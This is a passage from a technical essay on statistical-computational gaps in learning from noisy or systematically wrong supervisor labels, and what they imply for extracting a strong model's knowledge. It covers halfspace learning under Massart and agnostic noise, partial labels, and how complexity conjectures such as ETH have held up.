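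These figures compare the thresholds and don't give the signal strengths at which a particular test would succeed. The example is also at the edge of the theorem's range, because the theorem requires s to be smaller than √d by some power of d, and here s equals √d. Two random sets of s coordinates then share one coordinate on average. At this edge, ordinary principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction of highest variance without using sparsity, also needs a signal of order √(d/n), or 3.16. With d = 10⁸, the example is further inside the theorem's range, and the gap opens at about 83% accuracy and reaches its full size, a factor of 7.4, at about 62%.

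The lower bound that Yi and colleagues prove is slightly weaker than the formula for efficient algorithms, with s/(α²n) in place of s log d / (α²n). They expect a more careful analysis to restore the logarithm. In the original example, the proved gap appears only near 58% accuracy and reaches its full size near 53%. In the NIPS reviews of *More Supervision, Less Computation* (2016), two reviewers asked for experiments, but Yi and colleagues report none.

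Other kinds of evidence support the barrier when the labels are worthless. Löffler, Wein and Bandeira (2020), in *Computationally efficient sparse clustering*, show that low-degree polynomial tests fail below essentially the same threshold, which Brennan and Bresler had already derived by a reduction from a variant of planted clique. Löffler and colleagues also prove that if detection is hard in this range, no efficient algorithm can classify the points better than random guessing.

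### A few labels and many unlabelled points

The factor α² arises because nobody knows which labels are uncorrupted. At 60% accuracy, 20,000 of the 100,000 labels in the example are uncorrupted. If the supervisor could identify them, the learner could discard the rest, and the same averaging method would need a signal of about 0.69 instead of 3.16. The gap would shrink from a factor of 8.5 to about 1.9.

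*Semi-Supervised Sparse Gaussian Classification* (Azar and Nadler, 2024) analyses this situation, with correct labels on some points and none on the rest. It again takes two Gaussian classes whose means differ in s of d coordinates, and fixes the signal strength while d grows. The problem has three parameters, a, b and c (the paper uses other letters, which would clash with α and γ above). There are s = dᵃ relevant coordinates, with a between 0 and ½. The learner has 2b·s·log d / λ labelled points, where λ is a quarter of the squared distance between the means, and about sᶜ/λ² unlabelled ones. It aims to find nearly all the relevant coordinates, which would let it classify almost as well as if it knew both means.

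With labelled points alone, this is possible only if b exceeds 1 − a, however much computation the learner does. With unlabelled points alone, c slightly above 1 is enough for an exhaustive search, but the known efficient algorithms need c to be at least 2. Azar and Nadler's algorithm combines the two kinds of data:

1. It computes the difference between the labelled class averages and keeps the coordinates where this is largest. This discards most of the irrelevant coordinates but keeps far more than s.
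2. It applies PCA to the unlabelled points, using only the coordinates it kept. The s coordinates with the most weight in the result are its estimate of the relevant ones.

The algorithm succeeds if b exceeds 1 − ca. In the labelled averages, each relevant coordinate is about √(2b log d) standard deviations from zero. About d^(1−b) irrelevant coordinates are at least that far from zero by chance, so the learner can keep only slightly more than d^(1−b) coordinates, including nearly all the relevant ones. PCA then works if the roughly d^(ca) unlabelled points outnumber the remaining coordinates.

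When a = 0.4 and c = 1.5, the labelled points alone don't contain enough information for any algorithm to solve the problem if b is between 0.4 and 0.6. The unlabelled points do, but no efficient algorithm can extract it if the low-degree conjecture is right. An efficient algorithm can solve the problem using both. The saving in labels is modest, since 1.5 times as many labelled points would be enough on their own. If b is below ½ − a, here 0.1, low-degree tests can't even detect a difference between the classes using all the data. Azar and Nadler conjecture that finding the relevant coordinates is also hard when b is between 0.1 and 0.4, although the labelled points alone are then enough for detection.

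Their simulations used 100,000 coordinates, 100 of them relevant, with λ = 3 and 200 labelled points. By the formula above, a method using only labelled data would need about 460 points. When the labelled points were averaged, each relevant coordinate was about 2.4 standard deviations from zero, and about 1,400 irrelevant ones would be expected to reach that distance by chance. Over 50 random trials, the combined method came close to the lowest possible error rate, 4.2%, as the number of unlabelled points grew. Methods that used only one kind of data had much higher error rates.

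Unlabelled data can also contain useful information that is too hard to extract. Dughmi and Pour (2026), in *Relatively Smart II*, study learners that can access candidate rules only through an oracle, which returns a rule that best fits any labelled sample it is given. They hide one random rule among many that give almost every point the same label. Someone who knew the hidden rule would need only a few labels to decide whether to use it. The oracle can almost always answer with one of the other rules, so polynomially many calls almost never reveal the hidden one. An efficient learner therefore needs roughly the square of the number of labels that would otherwise be enough, even if it knows the exact distribution of the inputs.

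### What a language model's supervisor may violate

Both results assume that label errors are independent of the input. Such errors shrink the difference in every relevant coordinate by the same factor and create no difference elsewhere. But if a supervisor tended to mark long answers as correct, coordinates that record length would differ between answers marked correct and those marked incorrect, even if length were unrelated to the truth.

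When errors are independent, the supervisor can also be more accurate than any student could be. In the example, the gap opens at 80% label accuracy, where the signal is so weak that even a classifier that knew both means would be right only 62% of the time. Weak-to-strong generalization requires a student that can outperform its supervisor. Ignoring constants as before, the hard range includes signals strong enough for that only when label accuracy is below about 69%. At 60%, every signal in the range is strong enough, since the best possible classifier would be right between 62% and 81% of the time.

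The gap also appears only if the difference between the classes is sparse and small in every coordinate. Löffler and colleagues prove that if the means differ by enough in even one coordinate, an efficient algorithm can sort unlabelled points well with about as much data as an exhaustive search needs. A strong model that marked true statements with one pronounced feature would be an easy case. Azar and Nadler note that with two classes and no sparsity, efficient methods achieve the best possible error rates from either labelled or unlabelled data. A language model's features may fit either of these cases, or may be sparse only in a coordinate system that the extractor doesn't know.

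A supervisor is also unlikely to know the covariance matrix of a model's features. Davis, Díaz and Wang (2021), in *Clustering a mixture of Gaussians with unknown covariance*, study unlabelled data without sparsity. They prove that an apparently intractable search achieves the optimal error rate once the number of points is roughly proportional to the number of features. Their efficient algorithm needs a number of points proportional to the square of the number of features, and they conjecture that no efficient algorithm can do better. With 1,000 features, the search would need thousands of points and the efficient algorithm about a million. Not knowing the covariance matrix should hurt the label-based method much less, because that method uses only the variance of each feature, which is easy to estimate.

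Finally, a supervisor may have to choose among more than two answers. With two classes, efficient algorithms can find the best linear classifier despite random label errors, for any distribution of inputs. *Statistical Query Hardness of Multiclass Linear Classification with Random Classification Noise* (2025) proves that with three or more classes, no efficient statistical query algorithm can do this in general, even if the learner knows how often each class is mislabeled as each of the others.

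## Proofs about supervisors whose errors are systematic

A weak supervisor usually finds some questions harder than others, so its errors depend on the input. Learning theorists have worked out how much this matters for learning a halfspace, a classifier that labels an input by which side of a hyperplane it lies on. In elicitation, the input would be the strong model's representation, with d features, and the hyperplane might separate true statements from false ones.

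A learner can find a halfspace that fits correct labels in polynomial time. Each labelled input gives one linear inequality in the halfspace's unknown weights, and linear programming finds weights that satisfy all of them. A single wrong label can leave the inequalities with no solution, and what the learner can do then depends on how the wrong labels arise.

### Errors that ignore the input

The simplest model is random classification noise, which flips every label with the same probability η, below one half. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, explains why the more accurate of two classifiers still fits the noisy labels better on average. A classifier that errs on a fraction e of inputs disagrees with a fraction η + (1 − 2η)e of the noisy labels, and that fraction grows with e. If η is 10%, a perfect classifier disagrees with 10% of the labels,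 and one that errs on 5% of inputs disagrees with 14%. If η is 40%, the figures are 40% and 41%, so telling the two classifiers apart takes about 16 times as many labels.

However, an efficient learner can't simply search for the halfspace that fits best, because that search is NP-hard on arbitrary data. *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (Daniely, 2015) traces this result to Karp's early work on NP-hardness. Michael Kearns found a way to avoid the search. As Servedio describes it, Kearns proved that if an efficient statistical query algorithm can learn a class of rules from correct labels, then an efficient algorithm can also learn it under random classification noise, at any rate below one half.

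A statistical query algorithm uses the labels, written as +1 and −1, only to estimate averages of g(x) times the label, for functions g that it chooses. Flipping each label with probability η multiplies every such average by 1 − 2η, so the learner can recover the true average by dividing the noisy one by 1 − 2η. If η is 10% and the noisy average is 0.24, the true average is 0.3. Dividing also magnifies the sampling error, so the learner needs more data as η approaches one half, but the amount grows only polynomially in 1/(1 − 2η).

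Most standard learning algorithms have a version that needs only averages. Linear programming learns halfspaces from individual examples, but in the 1990s Blum and colleagues found a polynomial-time algorithm for them that fits the statistical query model. Kearns's theorem therefore covers halfspaces, as well as conjunctions and classifiers that take the sign of a low-degree polynomial. Parity is an exception, because Gaussian elimination learns it efficiently but no statistical query algorithm can.

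### Errors that depend on the input

Under Massart noise, the supervisor's error rate η(x) can vary between inputs in a way the learner doesn't know, but it never exceeds a bound η below one half. *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos, 2019) gives an equivalent description in which each label is correct with probability 1 − η, and otherwise an adversary chooses it.

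Each input's label is still more likely to be right than wrong, so the true halfspace fits unlimited data best. The fraction of labels it disagrees with is the average error rate, which learning theorists call OPT. A moderate amount of data is enough to get close to OPT. *Optimal SQ Lower Bounds for Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Nasser and Tiegel, 2022) gives the number of labels needed to come within ε of OPT as on the order of d log(1/ε) / ((1 − 2η)²ε). With d = 1,000 features, η = 40% and ε = 1%, that is about 12 million labels, ignoring constants.

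Kearns's correction no longer works, because the noise now shrinks each average by an unknown factor that depends on how g weights the inputs. Robert Sloan asked in 1988 whether an efficient algorithm could learn despite such noise. For three decades, nobody knew of one that reached even 49% error when the supervisor was wrong at most 1% of the time on any input.

The 2019 algorithm reaches an error of η + ε, measured against the supervisor's labels, for any distribution of inputs. It assigns each candidate hyperplane a loss. At a given input, the expected loss is

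(chance that the hyperplane disagrees with the label − λ) × distance from the hyperplane

with λ set close to η. For the true hyperplane, the first factor is never significantly above zero, so the hyperplane with the lowest average loss must have a loss of about zero or less. It follows that beyond some distance from that hyperplane, its error rate is at most about η. The algorithm finds this distance, uses the hyperplane to classify the inputs beyond it, and repeats the process on the rest. The result is a list of halfspaces to apply in order.

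Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that a single round of minimizing a convex loss over all inputs can fail to beat guessing, even if every input lies well away from the true hyperplane. They also prove that no other convex loss would bring the repeated version's error significantly below η.

### A supervisor who is right nine times in ten

Suppose a supervisor is wrong 40% of the time on a quarter of inputs and never wrong on the others. Only 10% of its labels are wrong, so the best halfspace disagrees with 10% of them. But η, the highest error rate on any input, is 40%, so the efficient algorithm's error is guaranteed only to be at most about 40%.

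The guarantee is even weaker when measured against the truth. A mistake on a clean input always adds a disagreement. On a noisy input, where the label is right 60% of the time, a mistake raises the chance of disagreement only from 40% to 60%. A classifier that disagrees with 40% of the labels is therefore wrong on between 30% and 50% of inputs, while the supervisor is wrong on 10%. The theorem thus allows a supervisor with 90% accuracy to produce a student with 50% accuracy, a performance gap recovered (PGR) of −4.

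Efficient algorithms don't appear able to give a better guarantee unless they know more about the inputs. Nasser and Tiegel prove that no efficient statistical query algorithm can guarantee an error below η. This holds even if every input's error rate is either 0 or η and the noisy inputs are so rare that the best halfspace disagrees with almost no labels, which is less noise than the supervisor in the example has.

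In their hard cases, a fraction 1 − η of the labels are positive, so a learner that always answers "positive" has an error of η. Each input starts as a point in a space of modest dimension. Positive and negative points have the same Gaussian distribution in every direction but one. Along that hidden direction, some intervals contain only negatives and some only positives. In the rest, the two mix, and at most a fraction η of the points are negative. The true rule labels a point negative only if it lies in an interval that contains only negatives. Both distributions match so many of a Gaussian's moments that averages estimated to a feasible accuracy don't reveal the hidden direction.

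This rule needs several intervals, so it isn't yet a halfspace. Nasser and Tiegel turn it into one by using products of the coordinates as features. For example, taking all products of up to five of 20 coordinates gives 53,130 features, counting the constant. The difficulty therefore comes more from the shape of the inputs than from the supervisor's few mistakes, though the mistakes matter because they stop linear programming from working.

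Statistical query bounds don't cover algorithms that use individual examples. *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2022) closes most of that gap with a reduction from learning with errors (LWE), the problem of solving noisy linear equations. If LWE with n unknowns takes more than 2^(n^c) time for every c below 1, then no polynomial-time learner can guarantee an error below some fixed fraction of η, even when OPT is close to zero.

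The reduction keeps only the noisy equations whose right-hand side falls near a chosen value. Their points lie close to a stack of evenly spaced parallel planes, and the direction of the stack encodes the secret. The reduction uses different values for positive and negative examples, so a halfspace can label the data almost perfectly, again after adding products as features. If the equations were pure noise, the labels would be nearly unrelated to the inputs. A learner that did well on the structured data could therefore distinguish noisy equations from pure noise, which would contradict the LWE assumption. The small errors in the equations also blur the planes and create regions where both labels are equally likely. Massart noise forbids such regions, so the reduction has to remove them.

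The assumption has to hold against subexponential-time algorithms because the hidden problem is tiny compared with the number of features. *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (2026) relies on the same kind of assumption for other classes of rules.

Very accurate supervisors are an exception. If OPT is below about (log d)/d, which is 0.7% for 1,000 features, a batch of labels large enough to learn from has a reasonable chance of containing no mistakes, so the learner can run linear programming on many batches and keep the best result.

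### Errors of any kind

Agnostic learning makes no assumptions about the supervisor, which can be wrong every time on some inputs. The learner tries to match the labels almost as often as the best halfspace does.

When the supervisor's errors are systematic, finding the halfspace that disagrees with the fewest labels no longer guarantees finding the truth. If the supervisor's own rule is a halfspace on the representation, it fits every label, and linear programming finds it quickly. The student then copies every mistake. This is a failure of identifiability, as with the human simulator, and it happens when learning is computationally easy. The hardness results concern labels that no halfspace fits perfectly.

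Daniely proves that no polynomial-time algorithm can then guarantee doing much better than chance. Even if some halfspace agrees with 99% of the labels, or any other fixed share below 100%, no such algorithm can guarantee an error below ½ − 1/d^c, for any positive constant c. The result holds for inputs made of +1s and −1s. It also holds if nearly all inputs lie a reasonable distance from the hyperplane, so a clear separation between true and false statements would not be enough to make the problem easy.

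The proof assumes that random K-XOR formulas are hard to refute. A K-XOR formula is a list of parity equations, each involving K of n variables. If the equations are random and numerous, every assignment to the variables satisfies only about half of them. The task is to distinguish such a list from one where a single assignment satisfies nearly all of the equations. Gaussian elimination solves this problem if that assignment satisfies every equation. If it fails a small constant fraction of them, the best known algorithms need about n^(K/2) equations. Daniely assumes that the problem is hard when the number of equations is n to a power of order √K log K. A version of the proof for statistical query algorithms needs no hardness assumption.

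Tiegel (2022), in *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems*, reaches the same conclusion from a worst-case assumption. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions. The assumption is that no subexponential algorithm can solve one of two problems on every lattice, even approximately: estimating the length of the shortest nonzero vector, or finding a full set of short independent vectors. Earlier reductions connect these problems to a continuous form of LWE, which Tiegel uses to build two stacks of thin parallel slabs, one positive and one negative, that interleave along a secret direction. An efficient algorithm cannot distinguish either stack on its own from a Gaussian. In high enough dimension, a halfspace on products of the coordinates separates the two stacks almost perfectly, but no efficient learner does noticeably better than guessing.

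This evidence is stronger than Daniely's in one respect, because an attack on typical lattices would not refute the assumption. In both cases, though, the inputs come from a distribution designed to hide a secret.

### Inputs that make the problem easier

If the features are Gaussian, the hidden slabs can't occur, and much better guarantees are possible. The table gives the time needed to come within ε of the best halfspace's error.

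| Supervisor's errors | Any inputs | Gaussian inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Independent of the input | polynomial | polynomial |
| Massart, hyperplane through the centre | apparently not polynomial | polynomial |
| Massart, any hyperplane | apparently not polynomial | d to a power of order log(1/ε) |
| Arbitrary | apparently not polynomial | d to a power of order 1/ε² |

With 1,000 features and ε = 0.1, the last two entries are about 10⁷ and 10³⁰⁰ steps if the unknown constants are 1. Neither running time can be improved much, because a statistical query lower bound matches the Massart entry, and Tiegel shows that the exponent for arbitrary errors is nearly optimal under the same lattice assumption.

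The third row needs a lot of computation only when the rule is lopsided. *Learning General Halfspaces with General Massart Noise under the Gaussian Distribution* (2021) gives an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows with log(1/γ), where γ is the share of inputs on the smaller side of the hyperplane. If true and false statements each made up at least a tenth of the inputs, the exponent would stay bounded as ε shrank. When errors are arbitrary, learning is easier if the student is allowed to do slightly worse than the best halfspace. Daniely notes that when the inputs are uniformly distributed, a polynomial-time algorithm can get within any fixed percentage of the best halfspace's error. If the best halfspace disagreed with 10% of the supervisor's labels, the student could then disagree with, for example, 11%.

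The inputs don't have to be exactly Gaussian. *Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise Under Structured Distributions* (2020) reviews algorithms for the broader family of log-concave distributions, whose densities have a single peak and fall off at least exponentially. The earliest algorithm had a running time whose exponent was itself exponential in a power of 1/(1 − 2η). For a supervisor with η = 40%, 1/(1 − 2η) is 5.

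A strong model's features are unlikely to fit any of these descriptions exactly, but a learner can test whether they are close enough. *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that either rejects the data or returns a classifier with a certificate that its error is nearly optimal. The algorithm first finds a candidate halfspace and divides the space into thin strips parallel to its boundary. It then checks that each strip contains about as many inputs as it would under a Gaussian distribution, that simple averages within the strip are close to their Gaussian values, and that no low-degree polynomial picks out a region where the candidate does worse than the noise bound allows.

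If the data pass the test, the certificate holds even if the assumptions are false. For a halfspace that splits the inputs fairly evenly, the running time is roughly d to the power 1/(1 − 2η)². Ignoring constants and logarithms, the exponent is about 1.6 at η = 10% and 25 at η = 40%, so the test is practical only for fairly reliable supervisors.

### Labels that leave several answers open

A supervisor who can't decide may narrow the answer down instead of guessing. *Amortized Variational Inference for Partial-Label Learning* (2025) describes partial-label learning, in which each input comes with a set of candidate labels, exactly one of which is true. With two possible answers, this creates no new computational problem. A set with one candidate gives the right answer and a set with both gives no information, so the learner can discard the sets with both and use linear programming on the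 rest. The remaining problem is that the supervisor may be decisive only on easy inputs.

Other kinds of ambiguity do make learning hard, if learning parity with noise (LPN) is as hard as researchers conjecture. For example, a supervisor might look at a batch of answers and report only what proportion are correct. *On the Complexity of Learning from Label Proportions* (2020) proves that, under the LPN conjecture, no efficient algorithm can learn certain parities from such reports, although they would be easy to learn from correct individual labels.

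*Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* reduces LPN to the problem of learning a hidden set's structure from random members of a corrupted copy. In the simplest version, the hidden set pairs every string x with the parity of its bits at secret positions, like a complete list of questions with their correct answers. The corrupted copy replaces some correct pairs with false ones. If the corruption is below a third of the set's size, only one hidden set of this form fits the copy, and polynomially many samples contain enough information to find its structure. But an efficient algorithm that found even a rough description of the set would solve LPN.

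The reduction randomly chooses which answers to corrupt and keeps that choice fixed. Samples from the corrupted list then look exactly like LPN examples until a question repeats, which almost never happens. To handle rougher descriptions, the construction lists several questions in each entry and lowers the noise. If the description may use up to four translated copies of a basic set when one would be enough, each entry has three questions, and a corruption limit of 30% corresponds to LPN with a noise rate of 1.25%.

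Efficient recovery is possible again if the learner can check whether a particular pair is on the corrupted list. The answers are no more reliable than the samples, because the list is the same. The learner benefits from choosing which pairs to check. For example, it can add three pairs known to be on the list and check whether their sum is also on it.

When an input has several correct answers, the obstacle can be statistical rather than computational. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that sees one correct answer per input, as in fine-tuning on human-written solutions. One of its examples has three possible answers. Under all but one of the candidate rules, answer 1 is always correct, along with either 2 or 3 depending on the input. Under the remaining rule, 2 and 3 are always correct and 1 never is. If the demonstrator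 never gives answer 1, no amount of data shows which kind of rule is true. The learner can find out by asking once whether 1 is correct, and can then give the same correct answer every time.

Even where demonstrations are enough, the learner may need a great many of them. If each input has up to ℓ correct answers, the number of demonstrations needed for an error of ε can grow as 1/ε^ℓ, while only about 1/ε examples would be needed if each showed the full set of correct answers. For three correct answers and an error of 1%, ignoring other factors, that is a million demonstrations compared with a hundred full sets.

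### Which errors supervisors make

The evidence is clearest against random classification noise, which assumes the same error rate on every input. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues cite work on human annotation in which error rates vary between inputs, and Burns and colleagues noted the same of small models. Neither finding shows that the rates stay below one half on every input, as the Massart model requires.

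A pool of human annotators may come close to meeting the Massart condition. If a different annotator labels each input, η(x) is the share of annotators who would get input x wrong, and it stays below one half wherever most of them know the answer. But majority voting can easily reduce these errors. If 40% of annotators are wrong about an input, a majority vote of 201 of them is wrong only about 0.2% of the time, and larger votes soon bring the error low enough for linear programming. The Massart hardness results apply to supervisors who give one label per input. Voting doesn't correct a misconception that most annotators share, but the Massart condition also fails in that case.

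A single small model, like those in the experiments by Burns and colleagues, always gives the same answer to the same input, so its error rate on any one input is either 0% or 100%. The Massart model could still describe its errors if they were scattered enough that the small model was right more often than not among inputs with similar representations. If the small model consistently misjudges some recognizable kind of input, only the agnostic model applies. Tampering that no human viewer can detect, as in the vault example, is such a case, because the viewer's answer is wrong every time.

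## How well the hardness assumptions have held up

Any claim that every efficient algorithm fails on these problems rests on an unproved conjecture. In October 2026, AI systems refuted one of the most widely used conjectures of this kind, the exponential time hypothesis (ETH).

### A conjecture that failed by a narrow margin

ETH concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some setting of n true-or-false variables satisfies every clause in a list. Each clause is an OR of up to three variables or their negations. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ steps. An algorithm from 1985 reduced this to about 1.618ⁿ, or 2^(0.69n) (Cook, 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*). ETH is Impagliazzo and Paturi's 1999 conjecture that, for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case.

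An internal Claude model found a faster algorithm on 16 October 2026 with no human input, according to Anthropic's *A 2^(o(n)) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). OpenAI announced its own refutation ten days later. Lance Fortnow's post on a complexity theory blog, Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as a polynomial factor times 2 to a power of order

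n × (log log n) / √(log n)

The fraction tends to zero, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any c. The algorithm also handles clauses of any fixed length, so it refutes the strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH) too, which held that the time needed approaches 2ⁿ as clauses get longer. In November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary, self-contained 18-page proof, which Cook (2026) describes in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

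The fraction shrinks extremely slowly. If the unknown constant is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the exponent is 0.75n for 2⁶⁴ variables and 0.5n for 2²⁵⁶, and the 1985 algorithm is faster up to about 2⁸⁵ variables. The actual constants are much worse. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the paper's own parameters that the algorithm does an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, and no computer could store a larger input.

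The theoretical loss is also small. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, propose returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH) of 1990. They prove it equivalent to the statement that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps, for any fixed ε above zero. The new algorithms are consistent with this, because their exponent, n × (log log n) / √(log n), outgrows n^(1−ε).

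Many old results based on ETH still hold under SH, with slightly weaker bounds. Suppose a reduction turns a 3-SAT formula of size s into an instance of another problem of size N = s^b. An algorithm that solved the new problem in 2^(N^(1/b−ε)) steps would then solve the formula in about 2^(s^(1−bε)) steps, which SH rules out. ETH would give a bound of the form 2^(N^(1/b)), so using SH lowers the exponent of N by only an arbitrarily small amount. This argument doesn't preserve results that depended on logarithmic factors in the exponent.

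Two other conjectures were refuted in the same month. One was that deciding whether three of n integers add up to zero takes about n² steps, and the other was that finding the shortest paths between all pairs of n points takes about n³. Bill Gasarch reports in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) that Anthropic's algorithms take n^1.9992 and n^2.9995 steps. For a million integers, ignoring constants, the first algorithm saves about 1% of the steps. A fourth conjecture, the unique games conjecture that certain approximation problems are NP-hard, turned out to be true.

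Two years earlier, Gasarch had drafted an explanation of why people believed the three conjectures that failed. Many researchers had looked for better algorithms without finding them, but no theorem supported the conjectures in the way that NP-completeness ties the difficulty of 3-SAT to that of every problem in NP. Much of the confidence in planted clique and learning parity with noise (LPN) also comes from failed searches for better algorithms. The October results are a reason to trust such evidence less, particularly as a guide to exact exponents. They are weaker evidence about statistical-computational gaps, which depend on whether a problem can be solved in polynomial time. The integer and shortest-path problems already had polynomial-time algorithms, and 3-SAT still has no known one.

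### Learning results that need a new foundation

Some hardness results for learning assume ETH. *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning Monotone Classes* (Bshouty, 2023) describes results by Koch, Strassle and Tan that assume a version of ETH for randomized algorithms. Under this assumption, they ruled out running times of around n^(log log s) for learning decision trees of size s, DNF formulas (ORs of ANDs) of size s, and juntas that depend on only log s of their n inputs. The results apply to learners that must work for every distribution of inputs and output a DNF formula.

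Researchers had also used SETH to argue that training a kernel classifier, or the last layer of a neural network, to high accuracy takes nearly quadratic time. Training a classifier on a strong model's representation to extract its knowledge is a similar task. But losing these results changes little here, because the difference between n² and n^1.9 steps is not a statistical-computational gap.

Fortnow points out that the failure of ETH doesn't make its consequences false. They need a different proof, and within weeks *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* gave one for juntas, based on the assumed hardness of learning with errors (LWE). For rules that depend on log N of N inputs, trying every set of inputs takes time N to a power of order log N. Under the LWE assumption, the paper rules out any algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than log N / (log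 log N)², whatever form the learner's answer takes. The ETH-based lower bound on the exponent was weaker, at about log log N.

The LWE assumption in this result has the same weakness as ETH, though, because a speed-up for LWE as slight as the one for 3-SAT would refute it. The assumption is that no algorithm solves LWE with n unknowns in 2^(o(n)) time, where o(n) is anything that grows more slowly than n. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues used a more robust assumption for halfspaces with Massart noise. They assumed only that LWE takes more than 2^(n^c) time for every c below 1, which would still hold after a speed-up of that size.

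### Why planted clique and noisy parity did not fall too

A fast enough algorithm for 3-SAT would also solve planted clique, LPN and LWE, since all three are search problems whose answers are easy to check, but the new algorithms are far too slow for this.

For planted clique, the dispute is about running times between polynomial and the n^(order log n) steps that exhaustive search takes. On a graph with n vertices, the new algorithm's running time has an exponent close to n, which makes it far slower than exhaustive search. Fortnow notes that there is no longer a proof that finding a clique of k vertices in an arbitrary graph takes time n to a power proportional to k, which ETH had implied. Brunner and colleagues mention a recent breakthrough algorithm for this problem, but on the instances they consider it improves only the constant in the exponent. With an improvement of that kind, finding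 a hidden clique of about 2 log₂ n vertices would still take quasi-polynomial time.

They also show that a worst-case relative of planted clique remains hard under SH. In the densest k-subgraph problem, the aim is to find the k vertices with the most edges among them. Even if the graph contains a clique of k vertices, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a solution within a factor of 2^((log n)^(1−ε)) of the best. This result does not apply to random graphs, but it shows that the refutation does not extend even to the nearest worst-case problem.

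In LPN, each equation sums about half of the n secret bits. Writing one equation in three-variable clauses takes a new variable for each partial sum, about n/2 in total, and at least n equations are needed. The formula therefore has on the order of n² variables, and the new algorithm would be slower on it than trying all 2ⁿ secrets. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) finds the same obstacle in graph problems whose solutions must be connected. The natural encoding of these problems needs about n log n variables, which is already enough to cancel the speed-up. LWE equations are as long as those in LPN and involve larger numbers.

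When labels are unlimited, even a perfect encoding of LPN with only n variables would not help, because the best known algorithm for LPN already takes 2 to a power of order n/log n, and that exponent grows more slowly than the new algorithm's. Cryptographers use LPN even though it was never exponentially hard in ETH's sense.

The K-XOR formulas behind Daniely's result on arbitrary label errors are more vulnerable to the new algorithm, because each equation has only K variables. A formula with a number of clauses proportional to n can therefore express whether some assignment satisfies nearly all of about n equations, and the algorithm decides this in 2^(o(n)) time. Daniely assumes only that this cannot be done in polynomial time, so the algorithm does not refute that assumption either.

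One kind of assumption can fail while the other holds for a more general reason. ETH is about worst cases, while planted clique and LPN are about typical ones, and mathematicians have proved very little that connects the two. Hirahara proved the best general result in 2021, and *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* (Goldberg, Hu and colleagues, 2026) discusses it. The result covers the polynomial hierarchy, a family of problems that includes all of NP. If every problem in the family is easy on average, then every one has a worst-case algorithm that runs in time 2^O(n/log n). Nobody has brought that down to polynomial time. Goldberg and colleagues prove that doing so is equivalent to relating two versions of a problem about the shortest program that prints a given string, and that a large class of standard proof techniques cannot do it in the worst case.

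### Fast algorithms that low-degree tests miss

For typical-case problems, failures of the low-degree predictions matter more than the failure of ETH. The oldest example is noiseless parities, where low-degree tests detect nothing but Gaussian elimination solves the problem easily. In 2018, Samuel Hopkins tried to exclude such cases by conjecturing that if tests of degree slightly above log n fail on a problem that is symmetric and has some noise, then no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it.

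Holmgren and Wein refuted that version in *Counterexamples to the Low-Degree Conjecture* (2020), using error-correcting codes. Suppose the planted data are a random codeword from a code in which any small group of positions looks exactly like random bits. A low-degree polynomial adds up products of small groups of entries, so its average is the same on codewords as on random bits. But if the code has an efficient decoder, the decoder can distinguish the two, because it can correct the noise and recover the codeword, while a random string is almost never close to a codeword. The counterexample relies on the kind of noise in Hopkins's statement, which replaced some entries and left the others exact. Holmgren and Wein proposed a fix, and also showed that the symmetry condition is necessary.

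A stronger form of the conjecture says that if polynomial tests of degree D fail, no algorithm can run much faster than n^D. Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues disproved it in *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (2025). They built a distribution over graphs, unchanged by any relabelling of the vertices, on which tests fail up to a degree of nearly n, so the conjecture would predict nearly exponential time. Their algorithm takes only n^(O(log n)) time. It tolerates noise because it can decode a polynomial hidden in the graph even when most of the values it reads are wrong.

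Planted clique belongs to the same formal class, since its data are also a graph with no preferred order of vertices, but the disproof doesn't refute its conjectured hardness. Exhaustive search already solves planted clique in n^(O(log n)) time, and the counterexample doesn't give a polynomial-time algorithm for any problem on which low-degree tests fail.

Lattice reduction, a family of algorithms that look for short vectors in a lattice, has overturned a prediction about clustering, which is closer to elicitation. Davis, Díaz and Wang conjectured that efficiently separating two Gaussian classes with an unknown covariance matrix takes a number of points proportional to the square of the number of features, d. Zadik, Song and colleagues found a special case in *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* (2022) where d + 1 points are enough. When d is 1,000, that is about a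 thousand points instead of about a million. In this special case, neither class has any spread along the direction that separates them, so every point's coordinate in that direction is exactly +1 or −1, up to scale.

The algorithm has two steps:

1. Any d + 1 points in d dimensions satisfy a linear relation, so it computes coefficients with which they add up to zero. The hidden coordinates must satisfy the same relation, which means that the coefficients, each with the sign of its point's class, also add up to zero.
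2. It then has to find those signs. Trying all of them would take 2^(d+1) attempts. Lattice reduction looks instead for any relation with fairly small whole-number multipliers, and if the coefficients have enough digits, the only such relation is the true one or a multiple of it.

Enough precision means on the order of d² binary digits, or about a million for 1,000 features. Computers usually store each of a neural network's features in 32 bits or fewer, and any real spread within the classes would obscure the digits well before the millionth. Low-degree tests and statistical query algorithms would fail in this special case, just as in the noisy one, because neither uses the exactness.

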